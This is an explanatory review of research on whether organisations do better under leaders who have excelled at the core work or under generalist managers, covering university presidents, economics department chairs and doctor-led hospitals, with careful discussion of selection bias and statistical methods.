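# Do expert leaders outperform generalist managers of specialists?

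## What an expert leader is and what would show that expertise matters

Universities, hospitals and research laboratories depend on specialists whose work few outsiders can do or even judge. The boards and governments that appoint their leaders can choose people who have excelled at the specialists' own work or people whose profession is management. Since the 1960s, researchers in management and economics have studied which group gets better results. The question now also applies to people who direct AI systems that carry out research, because those systems are better than their directors at some of it.

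Countries differ in how often doctors run hospitals. In England, a 1983 report by the deputy chairman of the supermarket chain J. Sainsbury began the move to put general managers in charge of public hospitals (Janke, Propper and Sadun, *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, 2019). In the United States, doctors ran only about 4 per cent of hospitals by 2009, which Goodall cites in *A Theory of Expert Leadership* (2012) as an extreme case of the turn to professional managers. In Chile, by contrast, 99 per cent of public hospital chief executives in 2004 were doctors (Muñoz and Otero, *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, 2025).

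Research has not settled whether organisations do better under expert leaders or generalist managers. Mohmad, Lee and Bakit (2024), in *Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds?*, found eight quantitative studies. Four favoured medical leaders, one favoured non-medical leaders, one found no difference and two had results that varied by performance measure. All eight compared different hospitals at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether leaders improved their hospitals or good hospitals attracted those leaders. Opinion on universities is also divided. Goodall (2009), in *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities*, tested whether accomplished scholars make better presidents or whether presidents mainly need managerial ability and scholarship makes no difference.

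### Four kinds of leader

The core work of an organisation is what its specialists do, such as research in a university or medical care in a hospital. Goodall counts people as core workers only if the organisation would no longer be what it is without them. In a hospital, this includes doctors and excludes nurses, though the exclusion of nurses is more debatable. An expert leader has practised the core work, usually with distinction. A generalist manager has training or experience in management but has never practised the core work. A hybrid leader has practised the core work and also trained in management, like a physician with a master's degree in health administration.

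A person can have experience of the core work, training in management, both or neither. The percentages below are the shares Muñoz and Otero recorded among chief executives of Chilean public hospitals just before those hospitals adopted a new recruitment system.

| | No management training | Management training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has practised the core work | Expert leader without management training (69%) | Hybrid leader (20%) |
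| Has not practised the core work | Generalist manager by experience alone, or a leader with neither background | Generalist manager with a management degree (5%) |

Another 5 per cent held degrees in other health professions and belong in the bottom row.

Most of the debate about hospital leaders compares doctors with managers, which mixes the effect of having practised medicine with the effect of having studied management, in proportions that vary from country to country. In the table, "doctors" covers both cells of the top row. "Managers" usually means the bottom right cell, but in practice researchers count everyone without a medical degree as a manager.

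Comparing hospital leaders by medical degree alone can mislead if their management training also differs. Suppose that management training adds ten points to a hospital's quality score and a medical degree adds nothing. In one country, a fifth of the doctors who run hospitals have management training, compared with nine tenths of the other chief executives. The doctors' hospitals gain two points on average and the others gain nine, so doctors appear to be worse by seven points. In a second country, four fifths of the doctors and three tenths of the other chief executives have the training, so doctors appear to be better by five points. Studies in the two countries would reach opposite conclusions about medical degrees, even though the degrees have no effect in either. Mohmad and colleagues note that one of the American studies in their review classified leaders by medical degree alone and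 did not account for education in health administration.

Leaders can have experience of the core work, management training, or both, and the informative comparisons are between groups that differ in only one of these. Comparing hybrid leaders, who are doctors with management training, to generalist managers with similar training would show what experience of the core work contributes. The contribution of management training can be studied by comparing hybrid leaders to doctors who lack it.

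### Goodall's theory of expert leadership

The best-known case for leaders who know the work is the theory of expert leadership, which Amanda Goodall developed from studies of universities and later extended to hospitals, basketball and motor racing. On the website of Bayes Business School, where Goodall is professor of leadership, the claim reads in brief: "Being a good manager alone is not sufficient." The fuller version makes expert leadership (EL) a function of three components:

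EL = f(IK, IE, LC)

IK stands for inherent knowledge, which combines technical knowledge of the core work, gained through education and practice, with high ability at it. Goodall calls this the principal factor. A scholar who gave up research early to become an administrator has the education and some of the practice but falls short on ability, and so is a weaker expert leader than a distinguished scholar. IE is industry experience, the time someone has spent in the sector. LC is leadership capabilities, which for Goodall include management skills learned in courses or earlier posts and personal traits such as resilience and self-control.

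A leader can have industry experience without inherent knowledge. A career hospital administrator may know a great deal about hospital finances and health policy but, on Goodall's account, still lacks the component that matters most, because the core work of a hospital is medicine.

Goodall does not specify the function f, so we don't know how much weight each input has or whether plenty of one can make up for a shortage of another. This affects what would count against the theory. Goodall insists that knowledge of the core work is no proxy for skill at managing and that experts "must also be excellent managers", so the theory's ideal leader is close to the hybrid leader in the table. People who believe in management training would be content with a hybrid leader too. The two camps disagree about whether a hospital that cannot find one should choose a distinguished doctor with no management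 training or a trained manager who has never treated a patient.

Goodall also says the theory may be weaker outside the settings where most of the supporting studies were done, which have one clear kind of specialist work and a published measure of success. When an organisation produces many different things, Goodall expects the leader's knowledge of any one of them to count for less.

### Chief executives, department heads and direct supervisors

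Some leaders are closer to the core work than others. A chief executive runs the whole organisation, and the theory of expert leadership is mainly about chief executives. The English hospitals that Janke and colleagues studied had 4,500 employees on average, so their chief executives could affect patient care only through budgets, appointments and other managers. A department head leads specialists in a single discipline. Goodall, McDowell and Singell (2015), in *Leadership and the Research Productivity of University Departments*, examined 169 heads of American economics departments, who hired the academic staff and ran daily business. A direct supervisor assigns tasks to individual specialists and sees what they produce.

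Evidence about one level of leadership does not apply to another without further argument. Technical knowledge could be much more useful to a supervisor who reads a draft every week than to a chief executive who never sees one. Research on hospitals often fails to separate the levels. Of the four studies in the review by Mohmad and colleagues that favoured medical leaders, three examined the presence of doctors or other clinicians on boards of directors, and only one examined chief executives. *Profit Pressures in Nonprofit Care* (Glenn, 2026) examined whole executive teams in American hospitals, and only 14 per cent of the 954 doctors on those teams were chief executives.

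### Knowing the field and knowing more than the staff

"Expertise" has two meanings in this debate. Absolute expertise is knowledge of a field, such as any qualified physician has of medicine. Relative expertise is knowledge compared with that of the people one leads. A competent physicist leading a laboratory full of Nobel laureates has plenty of absolute expertise but no relative expertise. The expertise gap is how much better the people or AI systems being directed are at the core work than the person directing them. A generalist hospital manager faces a wide gap in every ward, while a supervisor who is the best scientist in the group has no gap.

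Goodall sets the standard for leaders in relative terms, but the threshold varies. In one proposition, the leader should be at least as able as the best core workers; in another, matching the top 10 per cent is enough. The standard also depends on the organisation. Goodall thinks a laboratory at the frontier of its field may gain from having a Nobel laureate in charge, but one that runs routine tests probably would not.

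The studies, however, mostly measure absolute expertise. A chief executive either has a medical degree or doesn't, and the degree doesn't show how that person would compare with the hospital's surgeons. Citations, the references that other scholars make to someone's publications, give a finer measure for university presidents, but citation totals vary by discipline. A highly cited social scientist might have a lifetime total of about 1,200 and a molecular biologist more than 12,000. Goodall therefore adjusted each president's total for the citation habits of their discipline, so the resulting score measures how eminent someone is within one field.

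An eminent scholar who runs a university still knows less than the specialists in most of its departments. A molecular biologist who becomes president can follow the work of the biologists and perhaps some chemists, but is a layperson in history, law and engineering. In every department, though, such a president knows roughly how long research takes, how often it fails and what a strong candidate for a post looks like. If universities do improve under distinguished scholars, the president's ability to check the work cannot be the reason in most departments. Even within a single department, the head's expertise may not match a colleague's field. Goodall and colleagues sorted their heads of economics departments into eleven research fields, and a historian of economic thought is poorly placed to referee a paper in econometrics.

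### How selection can imitate an effect

In 2012 Goodall estimated that expert leaders contribute 15 to 20 per cent of organisational performance. The estimate draws on studies of universities, hospitals and sports teams, and Goodall acknowledges that researchers could not assign leaders to organisations at random in any of them. Leaders choose where to apply, and boards choose whom to appoint. This matching, called selection, can create a strong correlation between leaders' expertise and performance even where leaders make no difference.

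Among 100 hypothetical hospitals, 20 are excellent, and the chief executive has no effect on quality. The excellent hospitals hire doctors as chief executives 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because eminent doctors like to work there. The other 80 hire doctors 15 per cent of the time. Each group then has 12 hospitals led by doctors.

| | Excellent | Not excellent | Total | Share excellent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
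| Doctor as chief executive | 12 | 12 | 24 | 50% |
| Someone else as chief executive | 8 | 68 | 76 | about 11% |

Half of the doctor-led hospitals are excellent, compared with about one in nine of the others. A newspaper could truthfully report that doctor-led hospitals are nearly five times as likely to be excellent, but a board that replaced its manager with a doctor because of that report would gain nothing.

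In Glenn's data for 2010 to 2014, American nonprofit hospitals that always had a doctor on the executive team were larger and more often academic medical centres than those that never had one. The 62 that always had a doctor averaged 218 beds, and 51 per cent were academic centres. The 389 that never had one averaged 101 beds, and 20 per cent were academic centres. In universities, money and prestige attract candidates. Goodall observes that the most successful institutions have the widest choice and can appoint distinguished scholars simply because they are able to get them.

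Selection can also hide an effect. If governments sent their best chief executives to the worst hospitals, good leaders would be associated with bad results. Janke and colleagues looked for this pattern in England and found little sign of it. Management training is open to the same doubt as medical training, because better managers may be more likely to study management, as Muñoz and Otero warn.

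Economists studying heads of government have partly avoided the problem of deliberately timed leadership changes by looking at deaths in office. In a 2005 paper, Jones and Olken used 57 such deaths to show that national leaders affect economic growth. Goodall could not have done the same for university presidents, because too few die in office.

### What the statistical methods rule out

Researchers have fallen back on four methods, and each removes a different rival explanation.

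A time lag means measuring the leader first and the organisation's performance some years later. Goodall related the citations of British university presidents in the early 1990s to their universities' research ratings in 2001. The 2001 ratings cannot have caused appointments made a decade earlier, so the lag rules out the simplest form of reverse causation. It does less to rule out selection, because if excellent hospitals stay excellent, a ten-year lag would leave the table in the example above unchanged. Goodall therefore also examined the change in each university's ratings, and tested whether strong ratings in 1992 predicted a more distinguished president in 2001. That relationship was not statistically significant, though a sample of 55 universities could easily miss a modest one.

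Control variables let researchers compare organisations that are alike in measured respects. If researchers knew which of the 100 hospitals were excellent before their present chief executives arrived, they could compare those led by doctors with those led by others, first among the 20 excellent hospitals and then among the other 80. The apparent advantage of doctors would disappear. Goodall and colleagues controlled for a department's research output at the start of the head's term, its approximate size and the university's revenue. They also allowed for each department's own trend, in case highly cited scholars prefer to take over departments that are already improving. Controls cannot account for factors that nobody has measured. For example, a university that decides to become a serious research institution might both appoint a famous scholar and spend more on laboratories. Goodall and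 colleagues ask for "extreme caution" in reading their result as cause and effect.

Researchers estimate a chief executive's effect by following the same person through several posts. They split a hospital's results into a part that stays with the hospital whoever is in charge, a part that moves with the chief executive, a part due to the patients and the season, and an unexplained remainder. This requires executives who change hospitals, because otherwise the executive's effect can't be separated from the hospital's. Of the 673 chief executives Muñoz and Otero studied, only 78 had moved between hospitals. The method avoids crediting leaders with a hospital's lasting advantages, such as its size or its wealthy district. It can still be wrong if executives tend to arrive just as a hospital's results are starting to change for other reasons.

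The decisive check is whether a leader's results repeat when they move to another organisation. Janke and colleagues found that when an English hospital had unusually good or bad figures under a chief executive, the pattern typically did not repeat at that person's next hospital, although those who moved tended to have short stays, which gave them little time to have an effect. Where results do repeat, they reflect the whole person, so this check cannot separate the effect of medical knowledge from that of management training or temperament.

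Difference-in-differences requires a reform that reaches some organisations before others. Suppose that deaths per 100 patients fall from 3.0 to 2.6 in reformed hospitals and, over the same years, from 2.5 to 2.4 in hospitals not yet reformed. The estimated effect of the reform is the difference between the two improvements, 0.4 minus 0.1, or 0.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients. Comparing each hospital with its own past removes permanent differences between hospitals, and subtracting the second group's improvement removes changes that affect all hospitals equally, such as a new drug or a mild winter. The method assumes that death rates in both groups would have moved in parallel without the reform. Nobody can observe that directly, but Muñoz and Otero, who used the method to study Chile's change in recruitment, could check that death rates in the two groups had not been drifting apart beforehand.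 Their estimate is for the reform as a whole, and because Chile changed chief executives' pay as well as how it chose them, separating the effects of the two changes takes further evidence.

Each of these methods produces an estimate with a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance if the study were repeated on fresh data. Muñoz and Otero report an effect on the death rate of −0.081 on a logarithmic scale, a fall of about 8 per cent, with a standard error of 0.024. By convention, researchers treat roughly two standard errors on either side of the estimate as the range of plausible values, which here runs from a fall of about 3 per cent to one of about 12. They call the result statistically significant because this range excludes zero. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, here about −3.4, and a value beyond 2 in either direction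 usually counts as significant.

A small standard error protects only against chance. If the selection example had 10,000 hospitals instead of 100, in the same proportions, the doctors' advantage would have a tiny standard error and an enormous t-statistic, even though the chief executives would still have had no effect.

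## Scholarly distinction in university presidents and department chairs

The theory of expert leadership began with two heads of research universities whom Goodall had worked with closely. One was a distinguished scholar and the other had given up research early, and Goodall wondered whether the difference mattered. Both were academics, as were nearly all the leaders in the studies that followed. Those studies therefore provide a good deal of evidence on whether better scholars make better university leaders, but very little on whether scholars do better than professional managers.

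### Presidents of British universities, 1992 to 2001

Goodall's 2009 study of presidents covers 55 British universities founded before the expansion of 1992 and the 157 vice-chancellors, as presidents are called in Britain, who ran them over about twenty years. It measures research performance using the Research Assessment Exercise, in which panels of academics graded each department's research and the government used the grades to allocate research funding. Goodall counted how many departments in each university received one of the top three grades in 1992, 1996 and 2001. Counting every grade in the fives, the highest band, gave a similar pattern but was too generous, because by 2001 more than half of these universities' submissions were in that band.

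To adjust for discipline, Goodall gave each president a P-score, which is their lifetime citations divided by a threshold for highly cited authors in the same field. The threshold was 1,234 citations in molecular biology and 169 in economics, so a molecular biologist with 6,170 citations and an economist with 845 both score 5. The humanities had no threshold, so Goodall set one at 35 by scaling down the figure for the social sciences. A historian therefore gains a point for every 35 citations, and the scores of the ten or so presidents from the humanities are rougher than the rest. Presidents had earned about 95 per cent of their citations before they took office, so the score mostly reflects their earlier careers as researchers.

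The average P-score in 1992 was 5.15. At the five universities that gained the most top-rated departments between 1992 and 2001, presidents in the first half of that period had an average P-score of 13.6, compared with 3.1 at the five that gained the fewest.

Goodall then estimated how many more top-rated departments a university had for each extra point on its president's P-score. The table shows the estimates before controls, with t-statistics in brackets.

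| Presidents in office | Ratings | Top-rated departments at the later date | Change in top-rated departments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 1996 | 0.30 (2.29) | 0.13 (3.43) |
| 1996 | 2001 | 0.53 (3.04) | 0.08 (1.03) |
| 1990–94 average | 2001 | 0.42 (2.70) | 0.24 (3.27) |

In the bottom row, ten more points on the P-score are associated with about four more top-rated departments in 2001, or three once Goodall controls for the university's income and the president's age and discipline. That is a large difference, since the average university had fewer than ten such departments. The last column is better evidence, because big, rich universities have more departments of every kind and can also attract more eminent presidents. In that column, ten points are associated with gaining 2.4 more departments over nine years, when the average university gained just under four. Income is a strong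 predictor of the number of top-rated departments but not of the change, and controlling for it leaves the estimate at 0.22. However, the income figures leave out eight colleges of the University of London, including Imperial College and University College London, because separate accounts for 1992 were not available.

The link between presidents' citations and improvement is clear from 1992 to 1996 but not from 1996 to 2001. Goodall suggests that presidents may need longer than five years to change a university, but the first period lasted only four. Chance could also explain the difference, because the plausible range for the second period runs from about −0.07 to 0.23, which includes the first period's 0.13. The nine-year result doesn't show whether the link continued after 1996, because it includes the improvement from the first period.

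It is also hard to say whose work the ratings reflect. Goodall measured the citations of whoever was in office. Presidents in the 1990s stayed eight years on average, so some of those in the 1992 figures were close to leaving. At York and Southampton, two of the five universities that improved most, the distinguished scholars Goodall names took over in 1993 and 1994, so the 1992 scores for those universities are their predecessors'. At Cardiff, another of the five, Goodall names the president, a much-cited chemist, and the deputy in charge of research, a renowned psychologist.

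### Did success attract the scholars?

A university that is already improving may find it easier to recruit a famous scholar. Goodall checked for this by relating presidents' P-scores in 2001 to their universities' ratings in 1992, and found a coefficient of 0.035 with a t-statistic of 0.80.

This result is less reassuring than it seems. With 55 universities, a t-statistic of 0.80 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match, with a plausible range from about −0.16 to 0.36. The correlation between presidents' citations and later improvement over the nine years is about 0.4. The check therefore cannot rule out that a university's past success attracts highly cited presidents almost as strongly as those presidents seem to bring later success. One person may also have distorted the check. The sociologist Anthony Giddens, who ran the London School of Economics, had so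 many citations that he raised the average P-score for 2001 from 4.38 to 7.13. Goodall points out that Giddens cannot affect the main results, which use only earlier presidents, but the reverse-causation check uses the presidents of 2001, and Goodall does not report it without him.

A better test would compare changes in leadership with changes in results. Suppose one university replaces a little-cited president with a highly cited scholar, while another does the opposite. If scholars improve universities, the first university's results should improve and the second's should decline. Lasting advantages such as wealth or a good location would not affect the comparison, as in difference-in-differences. Goodall describes this test but could not run it. The test needed results over more than nine years, and the citation database did not go back far enough to score earlier presidents.

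Two later studies used changes of leader, although neither ran Goodall's test. Acemoglu, Yang and Zhou (2022), in *Power and the Direction of Research*, followed changes of leadership at 109 leading Chinese universities and used language-processing software to measure how closely each academic's publications resembled the leader's. Academics' research moved towards the new leader's immediately after the appointment, and not before. The timing makes selection an unlikely explanation, so academic leaders can evidently influence what their staff study. This does not show that the research improves, because a leader who knows one field well may draw people into it who would have done better work elsewhere.

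*University leaders and university performance in the United Kingdom* (Breakwell and Tytherleigh, 2010) covers 147 heads of universities in the United Kingdom outside Scotland who served at some point between 1999 and 2004, including heads of the former polytechnics that became universities in 1992. Breakwell was head of the University of Bath, and Goodall had interviewed her for her own research. Universities changed leader 93 times in the period. Those that changed their head did no better or worse afterwards than those that did not, on research income, total income, students' entry grades or completion rates.

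That finding doesn't contradict Goodall's. If half of the universities replaced a weak head with a strong one and half did the reverse, the gains and losses would cancel, and the average would show no effect however much heads mattered. Breakwell and Tytherleigh also did not match each university's results to the date its head changed, and they say this may have led them to underestimate the effect. Their data contain no citation counts. The closest proxy for distinction is whether the head held a fellowship, which was only weakly related to research income.

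The universities' research rankings barely changed between 1996 and 2001, with a rank correlation of 0.969, which is a more serious problem for the claim that presidents have much influence. The gap between old universities and former polytechnics explains some of that stability, and rankings probably changed more within Goodall's sample of old universities. Breakwell and Tytherleigh conclude that factors other than leadership explain most of the differences in performance, and that Goodall's correlation may reflect universities choosing heads who resemble them. Similar matching occurs around the world. According to *A Profile of Leaders in Elite Universities* (2026), 71 per cent of the heads of 89 elite universities came to the post from an elite university, and nearly half had worked at the one they now lead.

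### Chairs of American economics departments

The study by Goodall and colleagues covers 169 chairs of 58 economics departments between 1995 and 2010. They measured a department's output as its share of everything American economics departments published in eleven selective journals, adjusted for article length, co-authors and journal standing. For each chair, they compared the department's share in the first year of the term with its share in each later year, up to the year after the term ended.

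Departments improved more under more highly cited chairs. Each additional standard deviation in a chair's citations, or about 2,900 citations, was associated with a later rise in the department's output of about half a standard deviation. That rise equals roughly 0.3 percentage points of the national total, of which the departments averaged 1.5 per cent.

The gain of half a standard deviation is for a rise from zero citations to 2,900, and later gains are smaller. The average chair already had about 2,150. On the curve that Goodall and colleagues fitted, another 2,900 citations for that chair would go with a rise of only 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The curve peaks at between 9,100 and 9,800 citations and then turns down, but only ten chairs had more than 9,100, so there is little reason to believe in the downturn, though the diminishing returns before it are better supported.

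The number of papers a chair had published did not predict the department's improvement after controlling for citations. The papers chairs wrote during their terms did not predict it either, so the improvement was not just the chair's own work adding to the department's total. In terms of Goodall's theory, a publication count measures how much someone has practised the core work, while citations come closer to measuring how well they do it, so the result suggests that ability matters more than practice.

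Selection bias is probably a smaller problem here than in the study of presidents. Many American academics see the job of chair as a burden, and departments often fill it by rotation or persuasion, sometimes with people whose research has slowed down. A famous economist is therefore less likely to have competed for the job because the department was about to flourish. But the strongest research universities give more weight to a candidate's research record, so chairs aren't matched to departments at random.

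The citation counts present another difficulty. The authors included only articles that the chair had published before taking office, but they counted the citations to those articles in 2012, so someone who became chair in 2000 gets credit for twelve further years of citations. If a department's rise brings its members more attention, some of those citations may result from the department's success.

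A department might also benefit from having a star on its staff, whatever office the star holds. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, cited by Goodall and colleagues, studied 255 departments of evolutionary biology and found that a star's arrival helped attract other strong scientists. The average chair in the economics study had been at the university for more than fourteen years, so a recent arrival cannot explain most of the cases. But the study does not include a comparison with departments whose stars stayed out of administration, which would show whether putting the best scholar in charge helps.

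### How few leaders came from outside

Only two of Goodall's 55 universities had a non-academic president in the 1990s, compared with two in the 1980s and four between 2000 and 2005. Two people are too few to estimate how well non-academic presidents perform. The study of economics departments included no outsiders, and even the least cited chair had published in economics and had ten citations.

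Very few university presidents were among the world's leading researchers. In *Is There a Glass Ceiling for Highly Cited Scientists...?* (2010), Ioannidis found that two of 77 British university heads and six of 96 American ones were on a list of the most highly cited scientists. Studies of presidents therefore usually compare very good scholars with moderately good ones.

Goodall notes that virtually all of the roughly four hundred leaders in the wider research had first been deans or deputy heads, or had run large research centres. The results therefore offer some guidance to a governing board choosing between two professors with similar management experience. A board choosing between a professor and an executive from another industry would have to assume that the same pattern extends beyond the least distinguished professors to people who have never done research. Even a little-cited professor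 has spent years writing papers, applying for grants and judging candidates for posts, experience that an outsider lacks.

Goodall did not measure how much management experience each president had. If the less cited presidents had spent longer in administration, the results would suggest that extra scholarship was worth more than extra time as a manager. If the two groups had similar experience, the results can't be used to compare the value of the two.

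### Recruits from outside higher education

The most direct evidence for outsiders comes from *Who leads our universities?* (Harrison and Freeman, 2025), a policy note published in May 2025 by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank. Harrison and Freeman examined 153 people who were running British universities in February 2025. They compared each university's rank in two national league tables in the year its head took over with its latest rank. They also calculated a weighted measure of the change that gives more credit for movement near the top, where places are harder to gain.

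| Head's previous post | Complete University Guide, places gained | Weighted | Guardian, places gained | Weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside higher education | 0.6 | 1.3 | 10.2 | 5.3 |
| Vice-chancellor elsewhere | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Pro-vice-chancellor | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Deputy vice-chancellor | −1.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Provost | −2.0 | −1.1 | −7.0 | −5.1 |

Recruits from outside had the largest gains in three of the four columns. In the Complete University Guide, however, their average rise was less than one place, and former pro-vice-chancellors, who are senior academics one or two steps below the top, did better before weighting. The outsiders' rise of ten places in the Guardian's table is striking, but that table concentrates on teaching and used no information on research when Breakwell and Tytherleigh described it in 2010. An outsider could therefore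 do very well in it without improving the research that Goodall measured.

The average also comes from very few people, since only eight of the 153 had come from outside higher education. Harrison and Freeman excluded anyone who had been in post only since 2024 and any group with fewer than five members, so the figures for outsiders cover between five and eight universities. If all eight are included, they gained about 82 places in total, and a single university that climbed 50 places would account for more than half of that. The note gives no standard errors.

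Heads promoted from within did better than external appointments in the Guardian's table and worse in the Complete University Guide, which is another sign that these figures are unstable. Harrison and Freeman suggest that internal candidates may be better at improving teaching, but random movement in the tables could produce the same disagreement. They also point out that struggling universities may be more willing to try an unusual candidate and have more room to rise. Their weighting corrects for only part of this. A university that appoints an outsider after an exceptionally bad year will probably regain some places under any leader.

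Harrison and Freeman call their analysis exploratory and ask for further research before anyone relies on it, but they still urge universities to be brave and consider a wider range of candidates. Harrison is a partner at GatenbySanderson, a recruitment firm that works with universities and originally collected the data. The firm has a commercial interest in how universities search for leaders, which is a good reason for someone independent to repeat the study, though it does not show that the numbers are wrong.

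Press coverage made the result seem more relevant to the debate about expertise than it is. Times Higher Education's *Non-academic v-cs 'oversee biggest improvements in performance'* (2025) equated a last job outside higher education with having no academic background. One of the eight outsiders, Larry Kramer, came to the London School of Economics from the presidency of the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, but he had earlier been a law professor and the dean of Stanford Law School. The same difference in definition probably explains why Breakwell and Tytherleigh, who recorded the previous job, found that about 17 of their 147 heads had come from outside academic life, a much higher share than the two in 55 found by Goodall, who recorded the kind of career.

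More university presidents lack a conventional academic career in the United States than in Britain. According to the trade publication Higher Ed Dive, researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University examined 215 college presidents and found that only 54 per cent had come from tenured or tenure-track posts, the standard posts for American academics. The figure was 65 per cent at large doctoral universities. American data should therefore include enough presidents with and without such careers to compare the two groups, which British data do not.

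*University Presidents and Performance*, an American study of 114 research universities, tests whether presidents do better when their earlier management experience, in government or business, matches the kind of university they lead. Presidents with private-sector experience brought in more research funding and more private money. The study found little evidence that a good match improves student outcomes, overall resources or prestige. A university's age, endowment and students were more consistently related to its performance. Raising money is part of a president's job, but the funding result does not compare scholars with managers, because a president can have both private-sector experience and a scholarly record, as would a chemist who ran a company's laboratory before returning to a university.

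### Experience of management and the way departments are run

German professors grade their university's head, the rector, every year in a survey by their professional association. Bardowieck and Prinz, in *What Makes an Academic Leader Top of the Class?* (2025), analysed 785 average grades from this survey, given to 134 rectors between 2009 and 2025. Lower grades are better, as in German schools. Rectors who had already led another university received much better grades. Their odds of a worse grade were less than a twentieth of other rectors'. Each additional year in office raised the odds of a worse grade by about a fifth.

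Bardowieck and Prinz take the first result as support for choosing rectors for their managerial experience instead of their scholarship. Their data cannot show that, because the data include no measure of scholarship. Rectors with a previous presidency account for only about 3 per cent of the grades, and a university is unlikely to hire someone who failed in the same job elsewhere. The grades also partly reflect the university's reputation. Professors gave better grades at universities that ranked higher or had won the title of excellence in a national competition, while outside research funding made no significant difference.

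Good management can matter even when no professional manager is in charge. In *Herding Cats?*, McCormack, Propper and Smith (2013) interviewed the heads of 248 business, computer science, psychology and English departments at 112 British universities and scored how each department was run, using a method economists had developed for companies. Departments with higher scores did better in both teaching and research, even after adjusting for resources and past performance. Incentives for recruiting, keeping and promoting staff mattered most, and the department's own use of them mattered more than the university's central personnel office. Many of the 26 university heads Goodall interviewed also put recruitment at the centre of their work.

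This complicates the results on citations. McCormack and colleagues found that departments in older, research-intensive universities had higher management scores, and those universities are also well placed to attract distinguished scholars. Neither of Goodall's studies measured management practices, so some of the improvement that seems to come from eminent leaders may come from good management that their universities would have had anyway. But eminent scholars may also improve a department by managing it better, for example by knowing which young researchers to hire. To separate these explanations, researchers would need data on both the leader's citations and the department's management score, ideally before and after a change of leader.

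## Medical training in hospital chief executives

Hospitals are better than universities for comparing expert leaders with outsiders, because doctors run some hospitals and people who have never practised medicine run others. *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011) is the best-known comparison. It is the source of the claim, common in articles about hospital leadership, that quality scores are about 25 per cent higher where a doctor is in charge.

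### The 25 per cent figure

Goodall used the 2009 edition of "Best Hospitals", an annual ranking by the American magazine US News & World Report, to list the top 100 hospitals in each of three specialties, which were cancer, digestive disorders and heart disease. The magazine published only the top 50 in each specialty, so Goodall worked out the next 50 from the scores on its website. Goodall then looked up whether each chief executive had a medical degree, and counted three nurses as non-doctors. Some hospitals appear on more than one list, so the 300 entries cover fewer than 300 people.

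The magazine gives each hospital a score out of 100 in each specialty. The last column below shows the doctor-led hospitals' advantage as a percentage of the other hospitals' average.

| Specialty | Doctors among 100 chief executives | Average score under others | Extra points under doctors (t-statistic) | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer | 51 | 23.6 | 8.0 (3.3) | 34% |
| Digestive disorders | 34 | 18.9 | 9.2 (4.2) | 49% |
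| Heart disease | 37 | 22.4 | 9.1 (4.2) | 40% |

*Why The Best Hospitals Are Managed by Doctors* (Stoller, Goodall and Baker, 2022), a reprint of a 2016 Harvard Business Review article, states that doctor-run hospitals score 25 per cent higher than manager-run ones. That figure is not in Goodall's paper and matches none of the percentages above. It may come from dividing by the wrong average. In cancer, the manager-led hospitals scored 8.0 points below the doctor-led hospitals' 31.6, which is 25 per cent lower, but the doctor-led hospitals' lead should be calculated as a percentage of the manager-led score.

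The correct percentages are larger but not very meaningful, because the scale is arbitrary. The best cancer hospital scored 100 and the hundredth scored 19.3, but that doesn't mean patients fared five times as well at the best one. Standard deviations are a more useful measure. Hospitals run by doctors scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher in cancer and 0.8 higher in each of the other two specialties.

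A few outstanding hospitals account for part of the gap. Scores had a standard deviation of 16.3 among doctor-led cancer hospitals and 4.2 among the others. The others' scores were so close together that the hospital with 100 points must have been doctor-led, and leaving it out would cut the gap from 8.0 points to about 6.7. But the top hospitals do not account for the whole pattern, which also held when Goodall used ranks instead of scores and among hospitals that appeared on only one of the three lists.

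Goodall also checked the number of beds, which made no difference, but did not control for teaching status, wealth or how long the chief executive had been in post. Goodall accepts that selection could explain the gap but still finds it informative, because the best hospitals have the widest choice of candidates and they choose doctors. This is evidence of what successful boards prefer, but it is evidence about performance only if those boards know what makes a hospital good, and they may be choosing doctors for prestige or by tradition. Stoller and colleagues point out that the Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic, which topped the 2016 ranking, have had doctors in charge since they opened about a century ago. Neither therefore has a period under a manager for comparison.

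### Quality and money in the largest hospitals

*Does physician leadership affect hospital quality, operational efficiency, and financial performance?* (Tasi, Keswani and Bozic, 2017) compared the 115 largest American hospitals, using US News ratings and the accounts that hospitals file with Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Hospitals in doctor-led systems had higher ratings across all specialties and more inpatient days per bed, and both links remained in a model that included several factors. Total revenue and profit margins did not differ.

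The financial result offers some reassurance to boards that worry about doctors' business sense. Higher bed occupancy is less clearly a benefit of having a doctor in charge, since a famous hospital will fill its beds whoever runs it. The quality ratings come from the same magazine that Goodall used, so the agreement between the two studies does not show that the result would hold on another measure of quality.

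### Patients' ratings and safety grades

On other measures the doctors' advantage mostly disappears. *Comparison of Quality Measures From US Hospitals* (See et al., 2022) began with 6,162 American hospitals, of which 383 had doctors as chief executives, and used two sources of data on quality. One is a federal survey of discharged patients about their stay, with the answers converted into one to five stars. The other is the set of safety grades, from A to F, that the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit, publishes twice a year. Each source covered fewer than a third of the hospitals, so the comparison of patients' ratings includes 1,759 hospitals (131 doctor-led) and the comparison of safety grades includes 1,824 (166 doctor-led).

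See and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of cases where it happens divided by the number where it doesn't. For patients' willingness to recommend the hospital, 59 doctor-led hospitals received four or five stars and 72 received fewer, so their odds of a high rating were 0.82. For the other hospitals the numbers were 546 and 1,082, or odds of 0.50. The odds ratio is therefore about 1.6, where 1 would mean no difference. See and colleagues used all five star levels instead of a single cut-off and obtained 1.70, with a plausible range from 1.23 to 2.35.

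But doctor-led hospitals differed from the rest in other ways. Among hospitals with patient ratings, 24 per cent of the doctor-led ones were major teaching hospitals, compared with 5 per cent of the others, and 7 per cent were run for profit, compared with 24 per cent of the others. After adjustment for such differences, doctor-led hospitals had no statistically significant advantage on any measure.

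| Measure | Adjusted odds ratio for doctor-led hospitals | Plausible range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients would recommend the hospital | 1.38 | 0.98–1.93 |
| Summary of all patient ratings | 0.97 | 0.69–1.37 |
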